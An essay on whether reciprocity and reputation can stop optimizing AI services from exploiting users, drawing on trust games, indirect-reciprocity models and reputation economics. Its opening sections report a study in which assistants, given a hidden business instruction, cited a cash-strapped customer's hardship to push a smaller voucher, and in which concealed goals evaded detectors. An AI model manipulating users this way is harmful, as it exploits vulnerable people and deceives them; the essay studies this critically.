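# Can optimizing AI services sustain the reciprocity that trust depends on?

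## Trust and reciprocity between users and an optimizing service

Commercial trust usually rests on reciprocity. People go back to a shop, mechanic or website that treated them well, and after bad treatment they leave, complain or warn their friends. That gives a seller a reason to behave decently even when nobody is checking. AI services now take part in many of these exchanges. Chatbots advise people on money and travel, and recommenders choose which videos, posts or products people see. The companies that run these services often adjust them to raise a measured score, such as time spent, users' approval or sales. Sometimes the easiest way to raise the score is to take advantage of people who are lonely, short of money or unfamiliar with the product. Researchers can use both game theory and experiments to study whether reciprocity still protects users in those cases.

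In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an airline customer who tells the airline's chat assistant that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no further instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 sampled replies. The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives its assistant, to tell the assistant to promote the voucher. The assistant now recommended the voucher and gave the customer's money trouble as the reason ("Considering how tight things are right now"). A customer who follows that advice gives up $270. The customer can't read the system prompt or compare the advice with what the assistant would have said without the instruction.

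Fourteen of the 15 models in the study followed the goal of pushing the business's preferred option. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed it in 2.1% of replies or fewer. Across nine openly downloadable models, the share of replies that pushed the option rose from 13.9% without the goal to 54.1% with it. The customers were simulated, so these figures measure what the assistants wrote, not how many people would have taken the voucher.

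Whether an airline would want such an assistant depends on its customers. If they tend to discover the trick and book with someone else next time, the $270 isn't worth the lost business. If they never find out, or if no other airline flies the route, the airline gains the $270 and loses almost nothing. Users would like a cooperative equilibrium, in which they trust providers, providers treat them well, and neither side gains by changing its conduct alone. Such an equilibrium exists only under some conditions, so the question has no single answer.

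### The trust game

Economists study a simple version of this problem with the trust game, also known as the investment game. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first player sends any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to send back.

In a worked example from EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, two players start with $10 each. The first mover sends all $10, which is tripled, so the second mover now holds $40. Any return between $10 and $30 leaves both players at least as well off as they were at the start, but the second mover doesn't have to return anything. When the game is played only once, the first mover has no later round in which to respond, and nobody else learns what the second mover did. A second mover who cares only about money therefore keeps all $40. A first mover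 who expects this sends nothing, so both players leave with $10 and miss out on the extra $20 they could have shared.

Real people often trust each other in this game, and some reciprocate. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran it under conditions that ruled out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment. According to EconPort's summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average. Of the 28 second movers whose partners sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing and twelve returned more than their partner had sent. First movers lost about 50 cents on average by trusting. In a later group, who read a report of how the first 32 pairs had played before choosing, first movers gained an average of $1.10 by trusting.

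Across many such experiments, the average gain from trusting is small. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, cite a meta-analysis in which people returned about 37% of what they received. Because the amount sent is tripled, the sender breaks even when a third is returned. When the game is played only once, returning money always leaves the second mover with less, as Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. The people who returned money did so for other reasons, such as a social norm or the pleasure of being kind. A service tuned to raise sales has no such reasons unless somebody builds them in.

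The user of an AI service is in the same position as the first mover in the experiment. The user hands over money, attention or private facts, good advice multiplies their value, and the service determines how much of that value the user gets back. An important difference is that first movers could count the dollars that came back, while the airline customer can't easily tell whether the advice was good.

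### Reciprocity, reputation and checking

Repeating the game gives the second mover a reason to return something, because the first mover can now respond. In direct reciprocity, I treat you according to how you treated me. In indirect reciprocity, I treat you according to how you treated others, which I know from your reputation, meaning the beliefs about your past conduct that others hold and act on. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes reputation as a score that group members update when they see someone act or hear gossip about it. A traveller who avoids the airline after regretting a voucher practises direct reciprocity, while one who reads about the vouchers and books elsewhere practises indirect reciprocity.

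Direct reciprocity requires only a person's own memory of past dealings. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes indirect reciprocity as using the collective memory of a group. Indirect reciprocity can therefore protect people who use a service only once, but it requires information about past behavior to spread. In the simplest model, helping survives only if the probability of knowing a partner's record exceeds the ratio of what the helper gives up to what the recipient gains.

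The monitoring cost is the time, money or effort a user spends finding out what a service did. *When (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) gives the example of a sales chatbot, which cooperates by recommending products that match the customer's request and defects by steering the customer to something more expensive. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the chatbot and defects by asking for a human instead. To tell whether the chatbot cooperated, the customer would need to know the alternatives, the seller's deals with manufacturers and how the program works. Reading reviews doesn't remove the monitoring cost. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that telling real reviews from fake ones takes time, and that language models may make it harder.

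Users can sometimes protect themselves with little effort. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of roughly one sentence (about thirty tokens) removed the influence of sponsored recommendations in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. But users have to suspect a problem before they would think to make the request.

From here on, trust means relying on another party, with reduced checking, when that party could gain by letting you down. Han and colleagues turn this into a precise rule. A user starts by checking every interaction. Once good treatment has outnumbered bad by some threshold, the user checks only occasionally, with a fixed probability. If a check reveals bad treatment, the user goes back to checking every time. Suppose the threshold is 3, the probability is one in ten and there are 50 interactions with an honest partner. The user then makes about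 eight checks instead of 50. That saving is the whole benefit of trust, but a partner who turns dishonest after the third interaction can expect about ten rounds before the next check.

Much earlier modelling of AI governance equated trust with adoption, a user's one-time decision to use a system. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, argue that this confuses trust with one of its effects. A programmer who tests every line a chatbot writes has adopted the chatbot without trusting it, while one who pastes the code in unread also trusts it. Researchers can measure trust by observing reduced checking, without asking people how they feel. But users who can't check, or have given up trying, look the same by this measure as users who trust, so high measured trust in an opaque service may be partly resignation.

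### What makes a service "optimizing"

An optimizing service is a recommender, chatbot or agent whose behaviour somebody adjusts to raise a measured score. It has a score, a feedback signal that shows how each action affected the score, and a procedure that makes high-scoring actions more frequent. The cycle of feedback and adjustment repeats, often over a very large number of interactions.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company matches each ad to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, and that it uses ad performance and feedback to make ads more relevant. OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, this optimization affects which ads users see but not the advice they get.

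The airline's assistant is simpler because it followed a written instruction and nobody had trained it on voucher sales. Jiang and colleagues came a little closer to optimization when they offered the assistant 100 points for each success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. In the openly downloadable models, pushing then rose from 54.1% to 69.3% of replies. But the points existed only as words in a prompt, and the models received no feedback and were not adjusted. A service that learns from sales doesn't need a written instruction about vouchers. If replies that mention a customer's money worries sell more vouchers, training will favour such replies, and the company may not know why sales went up.

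Any score a service optimizes is a stand-in for what users want, and some scores are poor stand-ins. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps advertising out of its chatbot, notes that the most useful conversation may be a short one. A service that scored conversations by time spent would count that one as a failure.

### Who gains and who pays

The three parties to the exchange are the user, the system that produces the answers, and the provider, meaning the company that trains and runs the service and collects the revenue. Yan and colleagues make the model the second mover, which suits their study of what language models predict about repayment, but in a commercial service the provider keeps the money. In the payoffs that Bashir and colleagues assign, the company likewise earns revenue when people adopt the system, bears the extra cost of making it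 safe, and pays the penalty for an unsafe one.

So a user who wants to reward or punish anyone has to do something that affects the provider. Shouting at a chatbot costs the provider nothing. A thumbs-down changes the system only if the provider uses it in training, while cancelling a subscription punishes the provider by reducing its income. In the airline case, the model was trained by one company and deployed by another, the airline. An angry customer can leave the airline but probably doesn't know who trained the model.

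### Exploitation and helpful influence

All advice influences people, and a service may influence them strongly without wronging them. The trouble starts with vulnerabilities, which are lasting or temporary features of a user, such as loneliness, impatience or ignorance of the product, that let a service raise its score at the user's expense. A service exploits a user when it uses a vulnerability to raise the provider's score in a way the user would reject if fully informed.

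The voucher advice is exploitative. A customer who knew about the hidden instruction would be unlikely to accept poverty as a reason to take the smaller sum. In the same study, the airline told GPT-5.4-mini to sell seat selection, but the model advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it. Both replies used the customer's finances to influence a decision, but only the seat advice did so in the customer's interest.

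Many replies are harder to classify. A sentence that comforts an anxious customer can share most of its words with one that exploits the anxiety. Two people labelled 300 replies by hand for Jiang and colleagues. They agreed closely on whether a reply pushed an option (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but less well on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69).

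OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about labelled advertising. OpenAI argues that a marked ad, kept separate from an unchanged answer, leaves trust intact, and it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health. Anthropic objects that even separate ads give a company a reason to prolong conversations and encourage more frequent visits, and that advertising incentives tend to spread once revenue targets depend on them. Each company is defending its own source of income. By the definition above, a labelled ad for a meal kit beside a recipe is not exploitation, because the user can see that it is an ad and would probably not mind. An ad shown to someone because their past chats revealed that they were lonely or desperate might well be exploitation, even if it were labelled.

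### Five quantities that decide the outcome

Whether a provider gains by exploiting its users depends on five things, and the airline illustrates each of them.

- **The gain from exploitation** is what the provider earns beyond what honest treatment would bring. Here it is up to $270 for each customer who takes the voucher instead of the refund.
- **The chance that users notice** may be small. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants scored 17.9% at picking out the sponsored products a chatbot had promoted to them, and 9.5% when it concealed its intent.
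- **Users' response** is what those who notice then do. A customer who spots the trick, grumbles and books again costs the airline nothing.
- **The alternatives** determine whether leaving is possible. A second airline on the route is little help if it runs the same kind of assistant.
- **Penalties** are fines, damages and other costs that a court or regulator imposes.

The no-exploitation condition combines these quantities in an inequality for when exploiting users costs a provider at least as much as it earns. Users lose their influence over the provider if they don't notice the exploitation, don't respond to it or have no alternative. Having many airlines on the route doesn't help if nobody discovers what the assistant did. Penalties can still have an effect then, because an outside auditor may find what customers miss. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that could tell exploitative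 pushes from other pushes with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. Proving that the airline had ordered the push was much harder. When the hidden instructions also told the assistant to conceal its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling an ordered push from one the model had made unprompted.

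## How indirect reciprocity sustains cooperation and what information it needs

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two strangers meet, and chance makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither person gains or loses anything. If c is 1 and b is 5, a person who helps once and is helped once gains 4 overall. In any single meeting, though, the donor saves 1 by refusing, and a recipient who never meets that donor again cannot respond.

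In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed how helping can still benefit the helper. Each player in their model has an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one whenever the player helps and falls by one whenever the player refuses. A donor's strategy is a number k, and the donor helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Strategies therefore range from helping everyone (very low k) to helping nobody (very high k). In one simulation, 100 players averaged 2.5 meetings each per generation, and those who earned more left more offspring. By generation 166, every player used k = 0, which means helping anyone whose score isn't negative. The same two players almost never met twice, so direct reciprocity can't explain the result.

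The successful players were discriminators, who help people with a good record and refuse those with a bad one. They resemble tit-for-tat players, who copy whatever a partner did last time, except that discriminators draw on other people's experience with the partner.

### How well known a defector must be

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derives how much information this requires. Suppose a population contains helpers, who help everyone except people they know to be defectors, and defectors, who never help. Let q be the probability that a player knows another player's reputation. In each meeting, both players have a chance to help and to be helped.

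When two helpers meet, each loses c and gains b, for a net gain of b − c. When a defector meets a helper, the helper recognizes the defector with probability q and refuses to help. Otherwise the defector gains b and loses nothing, so its expected gain is (1 − q)b. Among helpers, helping therefore yields more than defecting when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a helper earns 4. If helpers recognize a defector one time in ten, the defector earns 4.5, more than a helper. If they recognize the defector one time in five, both earn 4, and if they do so half the time, the defector earns 2.5. In this example, cooperation therefore requires q to be above 0.2.

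The derivation assumes that nearly everyone else is already a helper. In a population of defectors, a lone helper loses c each time it fails to recognize a defector, so universal defection is stable too. The same payoffs imply that helpers do better than defectors only when their share of the population exceeds c(1 − q) / (q(b − c)). In the example, that share is a quarter when q is 0.5 and three quarters when q is 0.25. Players also need to interact enough times for a bad reputation to hurt them. In Nowak and Sigmund's mathematical model, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c) / (bq − c), which is about 2.3 when q is 0.5 and 9 when q is 0.25.

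Keeping q high is harder in large groups. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each act, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The number of meetings per player stayed the same, but in larger groups a smaller fraction of players saw each act.

### Judging the reason for a refusal

Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out a flaw in image scoring. A donor's score falls after any refusal, so discriminators damage their own reputation each time they refuse to help a defector.

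Suppose Anna meets Ben, whom everyone knows to be a defector. If she refuses to help him, she saves 1, but her score is bad until her next turn as a donor. If both roles are equally likely, she can expect to be a recipient once before then, and discriminators will refuse her the benefit of 5, so she would do better to help Ben. More generally, refusing saves her c but loses her about qb, so she does better to help a defector whenever q > c/b. Information good enough to make people help one another therefore also makes them help defectors, and then nobody punishes defection.

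Nowak and Sigmund's simulations produced an endless cycle. Discriminators displaced defectors. Once defectors were rare, players who helped everyone did as well as discriminators and spread by chance. Defectors then returned by exploiting these unconditional helpers. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

As a remedy, the economist Robert Sugden had already suggested in 1986 that a refusal to help should count as bad only if the recipient was in good standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically for assessment rules that sustain cooperation. Under each rule they studied, the verdict on a donor depends on whether the donor helped, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the donor was good or bad beforehand. That makes eight possible situations with two possible verdicts each, or 256 rules. *Moral assessment and moral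 hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015) recounts that only eight of them could sustain cooperation when everyone used them. Researchers call these rules the leading eight, and under all of them the verdict depends on more than whether the donor helped.

Under all eight rules, helping a good person earns or keeps a good name, and refusing a good person earns a bad one. A good person can refuse a bad person without losing their good name, and a bad person can recover by helping someone good. The rules differ on three points: whether a good person who helps a bad one stays good, whether a bad person who helps another bad person becomes good, and whether a bad person who refuses another bad person becomes good. Under any of the eight, Anna can refuse Ben, save 1 and keep her good name.

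The table compares image scoring with three rules that also take the recipient's reputation into account. Simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight, while shunning does not.

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
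| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated how much error these rules can tolerate when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. If the only error is that people mistake some defections for help, simple standing and stern judging are stable as long as the chance of recognizing a defection exceeds c/b, the same threshold as in 1998. With b = 5 and c = 1, up to 80% of defections could go unrecognized. If people also assign 10% of reputations wrongly and fail to deliver 10% of the help they intend, the limit drops to about 72%.

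It is less clear whether people weigh the reasons for a refusal. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which more than 75% of participants used one of four strategies that the paper's theory predicted. One strategy is to refuse only people who had refused someone helpful, which is close to simple standing. But another is to help everybody, and a third is to refuse anyone who refused last time, whatever the reason. So the 75% includes many people who may not have considered reasons. Sigmund notes that many experimental subjects seem content to judge the act alone, possibly because anything more takes too much mental effort.

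### When observers disagree

The leading eight work well when everyone holds the same opinion of each person. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) lists three reasons opinions can differ: only some people see a given act, individuals misjudge it, and people apply different rules.

Rules that take reasons into account are especially vulnerable to disagreement. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is bad, but Carol thinks he is good. Carol now marks Anna down for an unjustified refusal. If Dan still thinks well of Anna and helps her, under stern judging Carol marks him down too. Sigmund reports simulations by Satoshi Uchida of a population of stern judges. With even the smallest departure from perfect information, the players' opinions became unrelated in the long run, and each player thought well of any other with probability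 one half.

Simple standing holds up much better, because it never penalizes help. In Sigmund's approximation, which treats people's opinions as independent, the share of good opinions settles at 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the fraction of intended help that fails to arrive. If 1% fails, about 91% of opinions are good. Image scoring avoids disputes about reasons. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) explains that reputations under image scoring change in the same way whether people judge publicly or privately, since the recipient's standing doesn't matter. But image scoring still penalizes people who refuse to help defectors.

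The leading eight norms can sometimes sustain cooperation when information is private. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) found that these norms kept cooperation high in most scenarios even when players had only local information.

People can also fall back on their own experience. Direct and indirect reciprocity fit into a single model, in which each player keeps a private opinion of everyone else and can update it after their own meetings, after watching other people's, or both. Suppose players always judge their own meetings correctly but misread a meeting they watch with probability ε. Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting the same partner again exceeds c/b. With indirect reciprocity in a group of n people who all watch one another, that chance needs to exceed only

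c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

In a group of 50 people with b = 5 and c = 1, direct reciprocity requires a 20% chance of meeting again. Indirect reciprocity requires about 0.5% if observers make no mistakes and about 2% if they misread 30% of what they see. The two requirements are equal at a 40% error rate, and at 41% indirect reciprocity can't sustain cooperation. Reputation therefore helps most when people meet rarely and have fairly reliable information, while people who meet often can cooperate without it. Personal experience has an advantage only if it is more accurate than hearsay. If people misread their own meetings as often as other people's, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation wherever direct reciprocity can.

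In this model, cooperation through reputation relies on generous scoring, a forgiving version of image scoring. Observers always approve of help but hold a refusal against the donor only some of the time. Glynatsi and colleagues explain that, at the right frequency, a donor loses as much by refusing as she saves. With b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, observers should count one refusal in five. Anna then saves 1 by refusing Ben and loses a fifth of 5, also 1, on average. Because she does equally well whether she helps Ben or punishes him by refusing, other strategies can still drift in.

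### A fixed artificial agent among simulated people

In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) studied whether an artificial agent could limit the damage from private opinions. They simulated 100 people who could help everyone, help no one or discriminate, and who tended to copy whoever earned more. Without the agent, cooperation stayed close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, even when b was much larger than c. It was higher under image scoring but remained below 65%.

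The researchers then replaced some meetings between people with meetings between a person and the agent. The agent always used the discriminating strategy and held a single opinion of each person. Under image scoring and simple standing, a small share of meetings with the agent raised cooperation substantially. Under stern judging and shunning, a larger share was needed, after which cooperation suddenly became almost universal.

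The agent worked by widening the gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors, so that the people refused help were more often defectors. Whether people agreed about reputations mattered less. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where people had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad. An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that helped nobody usually reduced it too.

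People in this model judged the agent only by whether it helped, a simplification taken from experiments on how humans judge machines. When people judged the agent as they judged one another, it no longer reduced disagreement under stern judging. The study had no human participants, and the agent had no revenue to earn. With the agent present, most of the simulated people stopped discriminating and helped everyone, leaving the agent to deal with defectors. People can safely rely on this arrangement only as long as nobody can retune the agent for profit.

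### How far the results apply to AI services

Users and AI providers never swap roles. A donor in the donation game helps because they will later need help themselves, whereas a chatbot company helps its users because it wants their business. The trust game describes this relationship better. According to *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (2024), investors in that game evolve not to invest when roles are fixed and nothing else supports trust.

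Masuda and Nakamura (2012), in *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, added ratings to a trust game in which players are always either buyers or sellers. The buyer decides whether to pay, and the seller then either ships the goods or keeps the money. Some buyers rate the seller based on what happened, and all later buyers can see the rating. In one stable outcome, nobody buys and every seller would cheat. Under fairly generous conditions, there is also a stable outcome in which most sellers ship, some buyers check ratings and the rest buy without checking. If every buyer checked, nearly all sellers would be honest, and checking would mainly make buyers avoid honest sellers with mistaken bad ratings, so some buyers stop checking. Evolutionary models of AI users and developers also have fixed roles. In AI services, a minority of careful users could likewise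 protect the others, provided the service treats both groups alike.

Fixed roles also remove the flaw in image scoring, because users have no score to lose when they drop a bad service. Users therefore don't have the problem that the leading eight solve, and a simple rating of the provider's conduct may be enough. Sigmund makes a similar point about eBay, where a simple measure of customer satisfaction supported a high level of honesty without taking the customers' own reputations into account.

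Masuda and Nakamura assume that ratings are free and reach everyone at once. But *An Evolutionary Game Model with Punishment and Protection to Promote Trust* cites earlier research in which trust grew even though investors had to pay to learn about a trustee's past.

The small number of AI providers makes their reputations easier to learn. Cooperation declined in Nowak and Sigmund's larger groups because news of each act reached a smaller share of the players. Someone choosing among five chatbots has only five reputations to learn, and millions of people can contribute to each. Users who read the same published score will also agree on a provider's reputation, even if the score is inaccurate. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* notes that shared reputations arise naturally when a central authority makes all the assessments.

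Personalized conduct is a more serious problem. Usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation, and the user may not realize that anything went wrong. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the score for spotting sponsored products was 17.9%. Even if everyone who noticed told everyone else, that would be below the 20% required when b = 5 and c = 1. In *Information exchange in laboratory markets* (2020), people in the first mover's role passed on information about their partners in only 44.1% of possible cases. Multiplying the two rates gives about 8%, which would require b to be almost 13 times c for cooperation. The rates come from different experiments and nobody knows b and c for a real chatbot, so this only illustrates how quickly q can shrink.

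Low reporting matters less if a service treats everyone the same, because a single careful tester can then find out what millions of users will experience. Sigmund observes that both kinds of reciprocity assume consistent behaviour, so that past conduct predicts future conduct. In Masuda and Nakamura's model, sellers either always ship or always cheat. A service that adapts to each user need not be consistent. Suppose it exploits the loneliest 5% of its users and treats the other 95% well. If the exploited users notice at the 17.9% rate, fewer than 1% of all users have a complaint. The service's high rating would reflect honest reviews, but a lonely newcomer could learn almost nothing from it about how the service would treat them. Some exploited users might also rate the service highly because they enjoy its flattery.

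Agents in these models also usually give unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. Nowak's helpers assist anyone they don't know to be a defector, and the learning agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) treat an opponent as good when they can't see a reputation. If users do the same, a service that exploits them keeps its good reputation until someone reports it.

In the models, people also lose less by leaving than they often do in real life. A donor who refuses a defector saves c, and a buyer who avoids a cheat avoids a loss. Someone who leaves a chatbot may give up saved conversations, personal settings and the rest of a paid subscription. Glynatsi and colleagues analyse a version of the donation game in which punishing someone costs the punisher money. In that game, people punish only if it improves their reputation enough to cover the cost. Users earn no such reputation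 by abandoning a bad service, so self-interested users will leave only if they expect to be better off elsewhere, even when leaving would help protect others.

New users don't yet face these switching costs and are free to choose by reputation, so the condition on q applies best to competition for newcomers. A provider that can tell the two groups apart could treat newcomers well and exploit long-standing users who would find it hard to leave. Reputation would then protect long-standing users only if newcomers heard how the provider treated those users and expected the same treatment later.

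## When a provider's reputation makes exploitation unprofitable

A provider can profit now by exploiting its customers, but a good reputation brings in customers later. Economists studied how sellers weigh the two long before chatbots existed, in markets where customers can't check quality before they buy.

### Why honesty needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises and no managers who value honesty for its own sake. Before buying, customers can tell only whether a product falls below some minimum quality. A seller can therefore promise high quality, deliver the minimum and keep the money it saves. But customers freely share what they learn, so after one bad sale nobody buys high-quality goods from that seller again.

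Even this punishment fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. Honest sellers then earn nothing above their costs, so a cheat who loses every future customer gives up no future profit. Buyers foresee the cheating and pay only for minimum quality, and the good product disappears from the market. To keep sellers honest, the price must stay far enough above cost that the profit from future sales is worth more than the gain from one round of cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" paid by consumers.

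Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, compares two plans for a seller with a good name. Suppose the good product costs $10 to make, the minimum product costs $6 and the interest rate is 10% per period. A seller who "milks" the reputation sells the $6 product once at the good product's price, p, and leaves the market with p − 6. An honest seller earns p − 10 now and in every later period, which is worth 11(p − 10) today. The two plans pay the same when p is $10.40. In general,

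p = c + r(c − c₀),

where c is the cost of the good product, c₀ the cost of the minimum product and r the interest rate.

The premium is only 40 cents because buyers learn the product's quality after a single purchase. If they discover it only one time in ten, the formula uses r divided by 0.1 instead of r, which raises the premium to $4 and the price to $14. The premium also rises when purchases are far apart or the public is slow to change its mind. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium, because a seller who must spend at least $8 on the product saves less by cheating.

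The premium doesn't necessarily make sellers rich. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer must sell good products at the low price until buyers learn of their quality, and the later premium makes up for that loss. In Klein and Leffler's model, rivals compete the extra profit away by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. That spending is collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. An AI company's spending on its brand would serve as collateral, but its spending on chips would do so much less, because it could rent them to somebody else.

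### Deriving the no-exploitation condition

The same reasoning gives a rough test for an AI service. The inequality below illustrates the repeat-purchase argument, though neither Klein and Leffler nor Shapiro wrote it in this form. It uses six quantities:

- m is the provider's profit per period from a user it treats well.
- g is the extra profit from exploiting that user for one period.
- x is the chance per period that an exploited user finds out and leaves.
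- k is the number of other users who leave with them.
- F is the penalty the provider pays if the exploitation comes to light.
- δ is the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the provider gives to next period's profit relative to this period's.

Suppose a provider exploits a user today. It gains g at once. With probability x, it loses 1 + k users from the next period on. Each of them would have brought in m in that period, then m again in the one after, which counts for δm, and so on. The sum m + δm + δ²m + … equals m/(1 − δ), so the departures cost (1 + k)m/(1 − δ), and the penalty adds F. All of this happens one period from now, so the provider multiplies it by δ. The expected loss is therefore δx[(1 + k)m/(1 − δ) + F], and honesty pays when

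g ≤ δx[(1 + k)m/(1 − δ) + F].

The same inequality applies to a provider that plans to exploit the user in every period until the user leaves, because it faces the same gamble each time.

If m is 1, g is 0.5 and F is 0, exploitation raises the profit from a user by half. The table gives the smallest x that keeps the provider honest for these values.

| Discount factor δ | Nobody else leaves (k = 0) | Three others leave (k = 3) |
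| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.13% |

At δ = 0.9, a provider stays honest even if an exploited user would leave only about once in 18 periods. Rare exposure can discipline a patient provider because each lost user means losing profit over many future periods. An impatient provider with δ = 0.5 stays honest only if an exploited user would leave at least half the time. Patience also depends on whether the company expects to survive. If a provider with δ = 0.9 has a 30% chance of closing in each period, its effective discount factor is 0.63, and the required chance of the user leaving, x, rises from 5.6% to 29%. Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting more demand can be trusted at a smaller premium because it has more future sales to lose.

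A user counts toward x only if they notice the exploitation and leave. Suppose a fifth of users notice, close to the 17.9% in the experiment on sponsored products. If one in ten of those leaves, x is 2%. At δ = 0.9, that is enough to make exploitation unprofitable if each user who leaves takes three others along, but not if they leave alone.

In the airline example, the gain from exploitation was $270. Suppose the airline earns $30 a year from this customer and has a yearly δ of 0.9. The customer's future business, starting next year, is worth $270 today. Unless other customers also left or the airline faced a penalty, honesty would match the gain from exploitation only if exploitation were certain to lose this customer. This illustrates Klein and Leffler's point that a seller with thin margins on honest business has little to lose by cheating.

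A provider that can tell its users apart can apply the condition to each user separately. Suppose half the users are attentive, with an x of 10%, and half are inattentive, with an x of 2%. The average x is 6%, so at δ = 0.9 and k = 0 a provider that must treat everyone alike stays honest, but one that can personalize treats the attentive half well and exploits the other half.

Field evidence suggests that better information improves sellers' conduct. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that an outside change that made an anonymous online market more transparent significantly increased buyers' satisfaction with sellers. However, the condition depends on two assumptions that can be wrong: that x is a fixed number, and that users who find out understand what they have found.

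### Reputations that fade

Users often see only the results of a provider's conduct, so they may not know whether a poor recommendation is exploitation or an honest mistake. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under such conditions a seller can't permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that goes against its immediate interest.

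Cripps and colleagues explain why with a small game that can describe an AI service. The provider earns 2 by treating a trusting user well and 3 by exploiting one. With a wary user, it earns 0 for good treatment and 1 for exploitation, so exploiting either kind of user earns it 1 more in that period. A trusting user gets 3 if treated well and 0 if exploited, while a wary user gets 2 or 1, so trusting makes sense only if the chance of good treatment is at least 50%. Each user plays once, after seeing the record of earlier results. Users also think the provider might be committed to always treating people well.

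This possibility is valuable to the provider in the early periods, because a patient, self-interested provider can imitate the committed type and earn close to 2 per period. But after a long good record, one more bad result hardly changes anyone's opinion. Suppose bad results follow 10% of good treatment and 70% of exploitation, and users are 99.9% sure that the provider is committed. Even if they assume that an uncommitted provider always exploits people, a bad result lowers their confidence only to 99.3%. The provider can now exploit a user occasionally with almost no damage to its reputation, but the lapses build up in the record until users work out that it isn't committed. If users could see its conduct directly, a single lapse would reveal this, and fear of exposure could preserve the reputation indefinitely.

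Trust can survive even when users know the provider is self-interested. With the same error rates and δ = 0.9, the game has an equilibrium in which the provider exploits users half the time. Users always trust it after a good result and about 7% of the time after a bad one. The provider averages about 1.83 per period, slightly less than the 2 it would earn by always treating trusting users well. Users do no better by trusting than by staying wary. Repeat business therefore still influences the provider somewhat, but the provider gets most of the benefit.

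Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations require a source of new uncertainty, such as a chance that the seller's type changes. A new owner or a newly trained model could create this uncertainty about an AI service. Users would then have reason to watch recent results again, and a lapse would again hurt the provider.

A provider's incentives also depend on the kind of news that reaches users. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models firms that build up quality through investment. It finds that incentives to invest grow with reputation if buyers learn from bad news, but shrink with reputation if they learn from good news. Exploitation usually becomes public as bad news, so by that logic, the better a provider's reputation, the stronger its reason to avoid a scandal.

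### Honest experts who fear looking dishonest

Concern for reputation can also make an honest expert behave badly. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an expert whose wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the example step by step.

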